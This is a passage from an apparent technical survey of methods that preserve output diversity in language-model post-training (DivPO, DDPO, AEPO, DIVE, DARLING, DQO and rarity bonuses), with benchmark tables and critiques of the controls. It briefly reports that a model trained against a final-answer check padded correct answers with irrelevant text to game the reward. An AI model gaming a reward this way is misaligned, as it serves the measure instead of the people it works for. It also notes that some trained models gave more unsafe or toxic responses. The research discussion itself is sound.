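| ε = 6 | 7.43 | 6.96 | 7.23 | 6.89 |

With ε = 1 and the top half of the pairs, the model kept 86% of the full method's gain in variety, so the gain doesn't depend on the unequal pairs that ε = 6 allows. The MT-Bench scores fall slightly as the limit loosens, as we would expect if more of the chosen responses were worse than the rejected ones. But these differences are again smaller than the uncertainty.

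Samuel and colleagues showed the same tolerance when choosing which saved version of the model to keep. They picked the one with the most diverse answers to 100 held-out prompts, provided that its average reward was no more than 6 below the instruct model's. This rule allowed a large loss of quality, although the benchmark results show no loss that large.

### Weighting the loss by diversity

A developer can also keep all the preference pairs and make the unusual ones count for more. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, call their version diversified DPO, or DDPO. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

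L_DDPO = δ_c · L_DPO

Here δ_c is the deviation of the chosen response, based on its average embedding distance from the other responses to the prompt. Chung and colleagues rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and their sum is the number of responses. For example, average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 could become weights of 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67.

DDPO trains the model to prefer the higher-quality response in each pair and uses diversity to set how strongly the pair is weighted. It has no quality bar, so an odd, mediocre story can get a large weight as long as it beats a worse one. ReDiPO instead uses quality to select eligible pairs and trains the model to prefer the more diverse response in each.

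Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, with the more upvoted story as the chosen one. The best Llama model came close to the human stories in diversity and to GPT-4o in predicted upvotes. Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories by reading summaries, without knowing which model had written the stories. They found DDPO's set more diverse than ordinary DPO's in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%. But they agreed only weakly with one another about diversity, and the summaries hid any differences in style.

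DDPO also produced more varied stories than DivPO when the researchers limited the number of training responses per prompt, although DivPO's stories tended to get slightly higher predicted upvotes. With at most four responses per prompt, DDPO's quality fell. Chung and colleagues suspected that zero weights were the cause. The least unusual response gets a weight of zero when it is the chosen one, so the model learns nothing from it, and it makes up a larger share of a small pool. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to DPO's level but reduced diversity.

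Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities:

weight = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

Each score describes the chosen response and runs from 0 to 1, and the λ values set its weight. Diversity is the response's average distance from other responses, as in DDPO. Novelty compares the range of meanings among the response's words with that of the other preferred responses. Surprise measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and a reward model scores quality. Because the scores are added, high surprise can make up for low quality, which a separate quality bar would prevent.

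Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on about 42,000 pairs of human answers to creativity tests, such as finding new uses for an object. Their models scored higher on novelty, diversity and surprise than the original instruct models, but adding the quality term lowered the score for whichever of these the training targeted. In 320 human comparisons on a sentence-completion task, the version without the quality term beat every baseline on creativity, and the version with all four terms did slightly worse.

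The researchers also noticed that their models gave more unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. The weighting may not be the cause, because the training data included answers to tests of malevolent creativity. They reported this informally and gave no measured rate or comparison with ordinary DPO on the same data.

The direct comparison between DDPO and ReDiPO has a similar problem. Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with each method for the same number of steps, using 5,500 prompts from DDPO's Reddit data.

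| Training | Distinct count | MT-Bench | IFEval | HarmBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 4.2% | 28.8% |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 5.29 | 56.6% | 29.6% | 19.8% |
| ReDiPO | 5.88 | 7.38 | 81.7% | 7.5% | 28.7% |

DDPO gave more distinct answers but did far worse on everything else. However, it was trained on Reddit users' stories, while ReDiPO was trained on model responses that had passed safety and quality filters. Training an assistant to imitate Reddit fiction could damage its instruction following and its refusals, whatever weights DDPO uses. Applying DDPO's weights to ReDiPO's filtered responses would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

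### Choosing different responses before judging quality

Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization (AEPO) reverses the order of filtering and diversifying. Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, designed it for cases where human judgements are expensive. The method samples up to 128 responses per prompt, selects two of them by embedding distance, and only then asks an annotator which is better. For two responses a and b, it maximises:

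λ · d(a, b) − d̄(a) − d̄(b)

Here d(a, b) is the distance between the two responses, and d̄ is a response's average distance from the pool. The formula therefore favors two responses that differ from each other but are each typical of what the model writes. That makes AEPO less likely than DivPO to pick a very unusual response. But both responses may be bad, since the chosen one only has to be better than the other.

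Jinnai and Honda's *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the work, described the typicality term as a measure of quality. The published version calls it representativeness, which is more accurate because a model's typical answer can be poor.

The earlier version reports a test on Mistral 7B, with a reward model in place of human annotators. Models trained on two random responses per prompt beat the starting model in about 57% of comparisons. Models trained on AEPO's pairs won 60.3% with λ at 0.5 or 1, but only 55.3% with λ at 0, when AEPO picks the two most typical responses even if they are nearly identical. Each judgement is therefore more informative when the two responses differ. Scoring all 128 responses and pairing the best with the worst raised the win rate to 67.3%, but required 64 times as many annotations. These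 tests measured the quality of the trained models' answers but not their variety, so they are not evidence that diverse pairs prevent mode collapse.

### Best-against-worst pairs

The quality gains that researchers credit to diverse pairs could have a simpler cause. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and Xiao and colleagues found that this pairing stops helping as the pool of responses grows. They took up to 200 samples per prompt from four models, chose seven points on each prompt's range of reward scores, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives some of the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's reward scores.

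| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 43.1% | 42.6% |
| μ − 2σ | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| μ | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| μ + σ | 38.1% | 34.6% |

Replacing the worst response with a merely poor or even average one added about five points. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. One plausible reason is that the worst of 200 responses is so bad that telling it apart from a good one teaches the model little. Their remedy is to take the rejected response from only five random samples and the chosen one from the whole pool. With 400 samples, this raised the win rate from 42.0% to 49.1%.

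DivPO also often avoids using the worst response as the rejected one, because it picks the most common response in the low-scoring set. Its small lead over DPO on AlpacaEval could therefore come entirely from milder rejected responses rather than from novelty. Training on pairs with one response drawn at random from each of DivPO's chosen and rejected sets would test this. The DPO baseline in Samuel and colleagues' tests has the same weakness, since they kept the pairs with the largest score gaps. That baseline did not improve any of the three models on Arena-Hard.

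Avoiding extreme scores does not explain ReDiPO's gain in variety. Random pairs also seldom match the best response with the worst, but training on them raised Olmo's distinct count by only 0.19, compared with 1.86 for the full method. We also shouldn't expect ReDiPO to improve quality much. Xiao and colleagues found that pairs with small reward gaps trained the weakest models, although none did worse than the model it started from.

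## Fine-tuning on varied correct solutions

When a verifier can check answers, a developer can also train a model to imitate its own correct solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, the verifier discards the incorrect attempts, and the model trains on some or all of the correct ones. Researchers call this self-training, especially when each improved model generates the solutions for the next round.

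Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, so varied solutions are ones that take different steps. Most of a model's correct solutions take much the same steps, and training on all of them strengthens the model's tendency to use its most common method.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this method in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They used GSM8K, whose 7,473 training problems each come with a human-written solution. They fine-tuned a model on those solutions, had it attempt every training problem up to 100 times, and discarded any attempt with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the human solutions and selected surviving attempts.

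The selection method treats two solutions as different if their lists of equations differ in any way, including the order, so even a trivial rearrangement counts as a new solution. For a problem that asks what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, it keeps both a solution that computes 0.2 × 50 and one that computes 50 × 0.2. Yuan and colleagues defend this choice because it can teach the model that the order doesn't matter. When several solutions share a list of equations, the method keeps only one, preferring wording that is further from the other kept solutions in single-character edits.

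The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems, with one answer per problem. The counts of different solutions are for LLaMA 7B, and those for LLaMA 2 13B are almost the same.

| Samples per problem | Training solutions | Different solutions per problem | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human solutions only) | 7,400 | – | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 1.44 | 39.0% | 51.9% |
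| 12 | 22,000 | 2.20 | 41.6% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 35,000 | 3.94 | 40.7% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 47,000 | 5.25 | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| 100, keeping repeats | 400,000 | 5.25 | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 100 from each of four models | 104,000 | 12.84 | 49.3% | 55.4% |

On average, LLaMA 7B solved a training problem in 53 of 100 attempts, but those 53 solutions contained only about five different lists of equations. Accuracy rose with the number of different solutions, though unevenly. LLaMA 7B improved little beyond 12 samples per problem, while LLaMA 2 13B kept improving with more samples. Keeping every repeated solution made the training set more than eight times larger but lowered accuracy for three of the four models tested.

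Pooling solutions from four models gave LLaMA 7B its largest gain. The amount of data can't explain this, because the 400,000 solutions with repeats helped much less. But the pool also included solutions from stronger models, which may explain much of the improvement. LLaMA 2 13B, the strongest of the four, gained only 0.6 points from the same pool.

More accurate models don't necessarily produce more varied solutions. LLaMA 33B solved the training problems in 89 of 100 attempts, but it produced only 2.8 different solutions per problem, and training on them did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the human solutions. Training it on solutions pooled from the four smaller models raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 56.5%.

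### DIVE and the growing pool

Repeating the cycle can make the loss of variety worse, as it does in online DPO. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, tried to prevent this over six rounds of training with Mistral 7B. After fine-tuning the model on human solutions, they repeat these steps:

1. sample 10 or 50 solutions per problem from the current model and add them to the solutions from all earlier rounds
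2. split the pool into correct and incorrect solutions by their final answers
3. remove outliers, the solutions least like the rest
4. start a set with one random solution, then keep adding whichever solution makes the set most diverse
5. build up to five pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response
6. train the model on these pairs and those from earlier rounds.

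The loss combines DPO with imitation:

L = ½ L_DPO − ½ log π(y_c | x) / |y_c|

y_c is the correct solution and |y_c| is its length in tokens. The second term rewards a higher probability for the correct solution, which DPO alone may lower. Qin and colleagues describe using the same rule to select both correct and rejected solutions, so the rejected solutions should be varied too. DivPO instead rejects the most common poor response.

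The table compares DIVE with ordinary self-training and with each of its two main parts alone, using 50 samples per problem. MATH is a set of competition problems. The diversity scores cover only correct solutions, and each row comes from the best of the six rounds.

| Test and method | Range of wording | Distance in meaning | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
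| growing pool only | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| selection only | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| growing pool only | 0.635 | 0.247 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
| selection only | 0.694 | 0.264 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE increased the range of wording by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH, with little change in single-attempt accuracy. Most of the gain came from selection. When ordinary self-training took more samples without selection, its range of wording on GSM8K fell from 0.345 with 10 samples to 0.309 with 50.

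The extra variety did not help the model solve more problems. On MATH, the share solved in 50 attempts fell by two points, but this may be noise. All the MATH scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems and a standard error of about 2 points. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that DIVE skips any training problem for which the pool has no correct solution. The model can therefore learn new ways to reach answers it already finds, but it gets no examples for the problems it always fails.

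The growing pool keeps solutions that later models rarely write. Qin and colleagues compared it with replacing the pool with a larger set of fresh samples each round, with both pools growing from 10 to 60 solutions per problem. Keeping the old solutions gave more variety and required 60 samples per problem in total instead of 210. ReDiPO uses the base model for the same reason, while this method uses earlier versions of the model being trained.

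DIVE's solutions were also more varied when measured with two larger embedding models and, on GSM8K, by the number of different equation sequences. None of these measures was used in the selection.

### Removing the strangest solutions first

Qin and colleagues found that selecting for diversity alone could lower accuracy, and they suspected that it was picking poor, atypical solutions. They therefore included an outlier filter in DIVE. The filter, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the pool of solutions at random points along features computed from their embeddings. A solution counts as an outlier if it is isolated after only a few splits.

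Suppose a pool has 50 solutions to one problem, all with the correct final answer. Of these, 48 use algebra, one uses geometry, and one is a false pass with two errors that happen to cancel. If the last two are far from the rest, selecting five solutions for diversity will probably include both, raising their share from 4% of the pool to 40% of the selected set. An outlier filter may remove the false pass, but it may also remove the geometric solution for the same reason.

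The filter measures how typical a solution is, not how good it is, much like the representativeness term in AEPO. A strict filter would leave only variations on the usual method, and a loose one would let the oddest errors through. The growing pool may help, because geometric solutions will become less isolated if later rounds produce more of them, while a one-off error will stay isolated. However, an error that the model makes repeatedly would also become less isolated, and so harder to filter out.

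Qin and colleagues give no accuracy figures for selection without the filter and do not say how many solutions the filter removes. Their results therefore show that the whole procedure kept accuracy steady, but not that the filter was responsible.

### Comparing solutions step by step

Equation lists work for school arithmetic but not for long solutions that mix algebra, diagrams and false starts. Embedding the whole text doesn't work well either, because two solutions to one problem share so much of their content. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model summarise each solution in three to five steps, then embed each step separately. For solutions A and B, where A has the shorter summary, the distance is:

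D(A, B) = average over steps a in A of the lowest [1 − cos(a, b)] over steps b in B

If B only retells A in more detail, every step of A has a close match in B and the distance is near zero. One of the paper's examples asks for the constant term of a sum of two polynomial products. One solution expands everything, while the other multiplies only the constant terms. The embeddings of the full texts were 0.015 apart, about average for pairs in the paper's data. The step-by-step distance was 0.259, higher than for nearly 90% of pairs.

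To test the measure, Ju and colleagues used it to pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A judge model found different strategies in 53% of these pairs, compared with 40% of pairs picked using full-text embeddings and 27% of random pairs. The true rates are probably lower, because in a separate check the judge called 13 of 50 same-strategy pairs different.

Ju and colleagues repeatedly add the solution with the highest average distance from those already chosen. Like other uses of mean distance, this rule can favor tight clusters. If two very different solutions have been chosen, a near-copy of one may score higher than a third method that is moderately far from both. Scoring each candidate by its distance from the nearest chosen solution would avoid this.

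*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) uses a measure of variety tied more directly to training. It compares how well several slightly altered versions of the model predict the first 1,000 tokens of each solution. Solutions with similar patterns of prediction error change the model's weights in similar ways, so choosing solutions with different patterns should avoid redundant training. The method beat other ways of selecting data by up to 1.7%, but it also favours difficult solutions, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

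### More solutions, or solutions further apart

A model trained on many distinct solutions may improve simply because it has more examples. To test whether the distance between solutions matters, researchers need to compare it with a model trained on the same number of correct solutions chosen at random.

An appendix to Yuan and colleagues' paper reports a comparison close to such a test. LLaMA 7B reached 41.1% accuracy when trained on an eighth of the 400,000 solutions with repeats (about 50,000), and 41.7% when trained on the 47,000 solutions without repeats. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so removing repeats had no clear benefit for that model when the amount of data was similar.

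A random control can also show that a selection rule adds little, even when the selected subset works as well as the full set. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure, which is not a measure of diversity, and trained a model on the best 15,607. The model scored 69.5, the same as with the full set, but training on 15,607 random examples gave 69.0.

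Ju and colleagues included random controls when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 solutions. Their method first picks the 100 problems whose solutions differ most, then three solutions to each. Across three mathematics tests, it raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points over training on one random solution to each of 300 problems. Compared with three random solutions to each of 100 random problems, the gain was only 1.8 points. They also separated the choice of problems from the choice of solutions on the hardest problems in MATH-500:

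| Problems | Solutions | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| Random | Furthest apart | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| Most varied | Random | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| Most varied | Furthest apart | 52.6% | 79.3% |

On random problems, choosing solutions that were further apart added 0.19 points to pass@16. The test has 134 problems and the researchers ran it four times, so this is one extra success in 536. On problems with varied solutions, the same choice added about 0.9 points, or five successes. This makes sense because a model judged that 58% of the candidate problems had only one real strategy among their solutions, which leaves little to choose between. Both gains are small, but a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, also had a higher pass@16 than its random control on all three tests.

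Some of these solutions may have been wrong. Ju and colleagues had no answer key, so for their quality bar they used a language model to screen out unclear problems and unfinished solutions. Wrong solutions are likely to be far from the correct ones, so selecting for distance may have favoured errors and hidden some of the benefit of variety.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ran the largest comparison, reported in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They label each step of a solution by type, such as computation, checking or backtracking, and describe the solution by the order and frequency of those types. Their selector groups similar solutions into clusters and gives each cluster a share of the training set according to its size. Within a cluster, it starts with a solution near the centre, then repeatedly adds the one that is furthest from its nearest already-chosen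 solution. This requires no calls to a language model and took about three hours on one ordinary server for 2.1 million solutions.

In one experiment, a single model wrote every candidate solution, so differences between teacher models could not explain the result. The researchers trained one student model on a varied selection and another on the same number of solutions from near the centre of the pool, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. The student trained on varied solutions averaged 3.4 to 6.2 points higher in pass@8 across ten mathematics tests, depending on the size of the selection.

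But solutions from near the centre are deliberately repetitive, so the gap could come from harm caused by narrow data. Zhang and colleagues also compared their selector with random selection and several other rules on three public collections of solutions. It beat all of them, improving the average score by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. At an average score of 50%, a relative gain of 1.2% is only 0.6 percentage points, and each result comes from one training run.

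Maximizing the distance between chosen solutions does not seem to be the best target. On OpenThoughts3, a collection of about 456,000 solutions, the researchers tried repeatedly adding the solution furthest from those already chosen, without clusters. This rule used the same descriptions of the solutions but gave a worse model than the cluster-based method. It tends to fill the training set with solutions from the edges of the pool, while shares based on cluster size keep common methods well represented.

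Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied solutions help mainly by giving GRPO more problems with both successes and failures, the only ones it can learn from. Before reinforcement learning, they gave two models eight attempts at each of 64 problems. The model trained on varied solutions had slightly lower average accuracy, but it had both successes and failures on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the model trained on similar solutions. This five-problem difference fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it.

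## Rewarding variety among good answers in reinforcement learning

A developer building a training set can leave out responses that fail the quality bar. But in reinforcement learning, every sampled response usually gets a reward, so the developer has to combine the quality bar and the diversity criterion into one number. Depending on the formula, an unusual bad answer may still get a higher reward than an ordinary good one.

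### Gate, product and sum

Let q be a response's quality score, d its diversity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α the weight on diversity. The three usual formulas are:

strict gate: q + αd if the response passes the bar, otherwise q

product: q × d

sum: q + αd

The table applies them to four answers, with α = 1 and a quality bar of 0.5. The last column shows the product when every quality score is lowered by 1.

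| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Gate | Sum | Product | Product after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Rare, good | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| Rare, bad | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | −0.72 |
| Common, bad | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.14 |

Before the shift, all three formulas rank the rare good answer first, but only the gate ranks both bad answers below both good ones. With the sum, the rare bad answer scores higher than the common good one, which is the problem that filtering first was meant to solve. The same happens with the product, but only by a narrow margin. A smaller weight would fix the sum in this example, since any α between 0.17 and 0.86 ranks the rare good answer first and the common good one second. That range depends on the scale of the quality scores, so a weight that works with one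 reward model may fail with another.

Multiplying quality by diversity can misrank answers when quality scores are negative, because higher diversity then lowers the product. Subtracting the same amount from every quality score can therefore put a rare good answer below a common bad one, even though the gaps in quality are unchanged. Adding quality and diversity would still give the same ranking after this shift, and so would a quality gate if the developer lowered the bar by the same amount. Reward models trained on preference pairs can give negative scores. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 avoids the problem, and the product then works as a strict gate because a wrong answer gets 0 however unusual it is.

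### DARLING: quality times diversity

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which Li and colleagues compared with DivPO, uses the product:

r_DARLING(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) × Norm(Div(yᵢ))

Div is the share of the other responses in the group that a same-meaning classifier labels as different from yᵢ. Norm rescales this share to between 0 and 1. If five of eight responses express the same idea and the other three are distinct, the five each score 3/7 and the three each score 1. Without further rescaling, a repeated response would need 2.3 times the quality score of a distinct one to receive the same reward.

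Li and colleagues trained a classifier that reads up to 8,192 tokens, so it can handle longer responses than the NoveltyBench classifier. They used a different classifier for mathematics because the human labels came from open-ended prompts. For this one, they had Llama 3.3 70B label pairs of solutions written by eight models, then trained a smaller embedding model on those labels.

DARLING also changes GRPO in two ways. First, it averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. GRPO averages within each response first, which Li and colleagues say favours long responses. Second, DARLING subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the rewards for one prompt differ by about 0.01, mostly through noise, and those for another differ by about 1, dividing gives both prompts advantages of the same typical size, so the noise counts as much as the real differences.

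Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the WildChat prompts from their DivPO comparison, with eight responses per prompt. The table gives the distinct count on NoveltyBench, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, and a creative-writing rating from EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the judge.

| Model and training | Distinct count | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | EQ-Bench |
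|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 |
| with GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 |
| with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 |
| 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 |
| with GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1,261 |
| with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1,531 |

On the 8B model, DARLING kept the variety that GRPO removed but added little to what the model had before training. On the 70B model, which started with much less variety, DARLING added 1.31 distinct answers per ten answers. DARLING also scored higher than GRPO on every measure of quality.

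When asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet, the 70B model answered Amazon all four times before training with DARLING. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. It also gave several lines of reasons each time, although the prompt asked for a single suggestion without the thought process. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a user who wanted only a name would get the same answer twice.

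Some of the gain in quality comes from dropping the division, not from rewarding diversity. The GRPO baseline in the table above kept the division, but Li and colleagues also tested the 8B model with and without it:

| Reward | Distinct count, with division | Without | AlpacaEval, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Quality × diversity | 3.35 | 5.49 | 51.6% | 55.2% |

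When neither method divides, DARLING's lead on AlpacaEval shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.6. Its lead in distinct answers stays above three, so the diversity reward accounts for nearly all of the extra variety. But the diversity reward works well only when the division is removed. With division, it recovers less than half of what GRPO loses.

Multiplying quality and diversity rather than adding them mattered much less. When Li and colleagues put the two on the same scale and added them, the distinct count was 5.23, compared with 5.49 for the product. The sum scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval, two points below the product, and 69.2% on creative writing, slightly above it. They prefer the product mainly because it doesn't require rescaling the quality score or tuning a weight. The sum's weakness in the four-answer example evidently did little harm here, perhaps because a good instruct model rarely writes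 responses that are both very odd and very bad.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 math problems, using a verifier that scored answers 0 or 1, then tested them on four sets of competition problems. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised average pass@1 by 3.5 points on the 4B model and 1.9 points on the 14B model. It raised pass@128 by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. The largest gains came on HMMT, the hardest of the four sets. The 4B model's pass@128 on HMMT was 26.7% after training with GRPO, about the same as before training, and 39.2% with DARLING.

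### DQO: adding diversity to the reward

DQO, the method of Chen and colleagues that scores a group by a determinant, uses a sum. For k responses to a prompt, it maximises:

Σ r(yᵢ) + α log det(L + I) − β KL

L and I are the similarity and identity matrices defined earlier, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. Giving every response the whole group's diversity score would make the training signal noisy. Chen and colleagues therefore credit each response only with what it adds:

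r(yᵢ) + α log[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

L₋ᵢ is L without response i, and its identity matrix shrinks to match.

The paper shows that this bonus lies between 0 and log(1 + k), but the true range is narrower, from log(1 + 1/k), when all the responses are identical, to log 2, when the response is at right angles to the others. With four responses, these limits are 0.22 and 0.69. At α = 1, diversity can therefore make up for a quality gap of at most 0.47, measured in rewards that Chen and colleagues divide by an observed maximum. The rare bad answer in the example above is 0.6 behind the common good one in quality, so it could overtake the good one at α = 2 but not at α = 1.

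The table compares DQO with reward-only training on Dolly and GSM8K. For Dolly, the one-sample column gives the reward-model score of a single response, and the ten-sample column gives the score of the best of ten. For GSM8K, the columns give pass@1 and pass@10. The entropy method adds a reward for unpredictable tokens.

| Task and training | One sample | Ten samples | Distinct four-word sequences |
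|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, reward only | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.64 |
| with entropy | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.75 |
| with DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K, reward only | 76.8% | 87.9% | 0.32 |
| with entropy | 77.0% | 92.6% | 0.38 |
| with DQO | 76.3% | 91.2% | 0.42 |

DQO improved the best of ten answers on both tasks, with little or no loss in the quality of a single answer. The entropy method did slightly better on GSM8K but lost quality on Dolly. Dolly also showed the risk of using a sum. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 1 to 2, the share of distinct sequences rose to 0.82, but the average reward fell to 5.42, below the score for reward-only training.

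On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues trained with a reward model instead of a final-answer check, because the check led the model to pad correct answers with irrelevant text. DQO is therefore hard to use where a verifier is the only measure of quality.

### Rewarding proofs the model rarely writes

One simple method gives a bonus only to correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tests this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This checking almost eliminates incorrect proofs that pass as correct, which the bonus could otherwise reinforce more than ordinary correct proofs.

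Ordinary GRPO improved the prover's success within 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts it did worse than the model before training. He and colleagues explain this with a calculation. If training multiplies the probability of solving a theorem on each attempt by 1.2, a theorem that starts with a 1 in 512 chance goes from a 63% to a 70% chance of being solved within 512 attempts. A theorem that starts with a chance of one half was already almost certain to be solved within that many attempts. Gains at large numbers of attempts must therefore come from proofs that the model rarely writes, and GRPO seldom made the rarest correct proofs in each group more likely.

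Their bonus ranks the G responses in a group from most to least probable and changes the reward to:

r = R × [1 − β(G − rank)/G]

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and He and colleagues set β to 0.25. A valid proof earns about 0.75 if it is the most probable and nearly 1 if it is the least probable, so any valid proof earns more than any invalid one. They leave out of training any group in which every attempt succeeds, which prevents rarity alone from driving an update.

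They also found that updating the model two or three times on each batch helps. The first update raises the probability of common proofs to GRPO's limit on each change, so later updates act mostly on the rarer ones. The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved in a single pass, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
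| None | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,008 |
| Rarity bonus, stronger KL penalty | 1 | 8,023 |
| Rarity bonus, stronger KL penalty | 2 | 8,065 |

A second update helped nearly as much as the bonus, but it adds 70 seconds to the roughly 190 seconds each batch takes. When both runs used two updates, the bonus added only 57 theorems. A stronger KL penalty alone stopped the decline at large sample sizes but did not improve much on the starting model.

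The bonus works less well outside formal proofs. When Li and colleagues applied it to the 8B chat model, the distinct count was 3.53, better than GRPO's 2.08 but well below the 5.28 before training. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that it raised the share of distinct four-word sequences to 0.86 but cut pass@10 to 80.4%, compared with 87.9% for GRPO. In ordinary prose, a model can earn the bonus by rewording a familiar solution.

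### Rewarding rare strategies

Grouping solutions by method can help avoid rewarding mere rewording. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, in which a larger language model sorts all eight attempts at a problem by high-level strategy. Training then divides each attempt's GRPO advantage by f^α, where f is the number of attempts in its strategy group and α is between 0 and 1.

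Suppose four attempts solve a problem with algebra, one solves it with geometry, and three fail. GRPO gives each correct attempt an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. With α = 1, the geometric solution still gets +0.77 and each algebraic solution gets +0.19, so the two strategies receive the same total credit.

The same division applies to failures. Each of the three failed attempts gets a penalty of −0.43 if they share a strategy, but the full −1.29 if their strategies all differ. The method therefore penalizes unusual failures more than repeated ones, which may discourage the model from trying new strategies that don't work at first.

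Hu and colleagues summarise their results by the average height of the pass@k curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with k from 1 to 128.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Uniqueness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME competition problems | 0.207 | 0.184 | 0.242 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 0.202 | 0.182 | 0.220 |
| Olympiad physics | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.299 |
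| Medical cases | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.632 |

On both mathematics tests, GRPO lowered the curve and the new method raised it. Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and counted how many of the methods appeared among 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of five methods to all five. The comparison did not include a GRPO-trained model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding rare strategies.

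### Measuring novelty against a frozen model

Instead of asking what is rare now, a developer can ask what was rare before reinforcement learning began. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, took this approach in May 2026. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on solutions to logic puzzles, gave it reinforcement learning on more puzzles, and tested it on difficult mathematics. Their bonus is a strict gate:

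reward = verifier reward + 0.1 × z, for correct responses only

To compute z, they score each token by how improbable the frozen fine-tuned model finds it and average the 100 highest scores. z is the number of standard deviations by which this average differs from those of the other correct responses to the same puzzle, limited to between −2 and 2. They use only the highest scores because the responses run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over all the tokens would hardly differ between responses.

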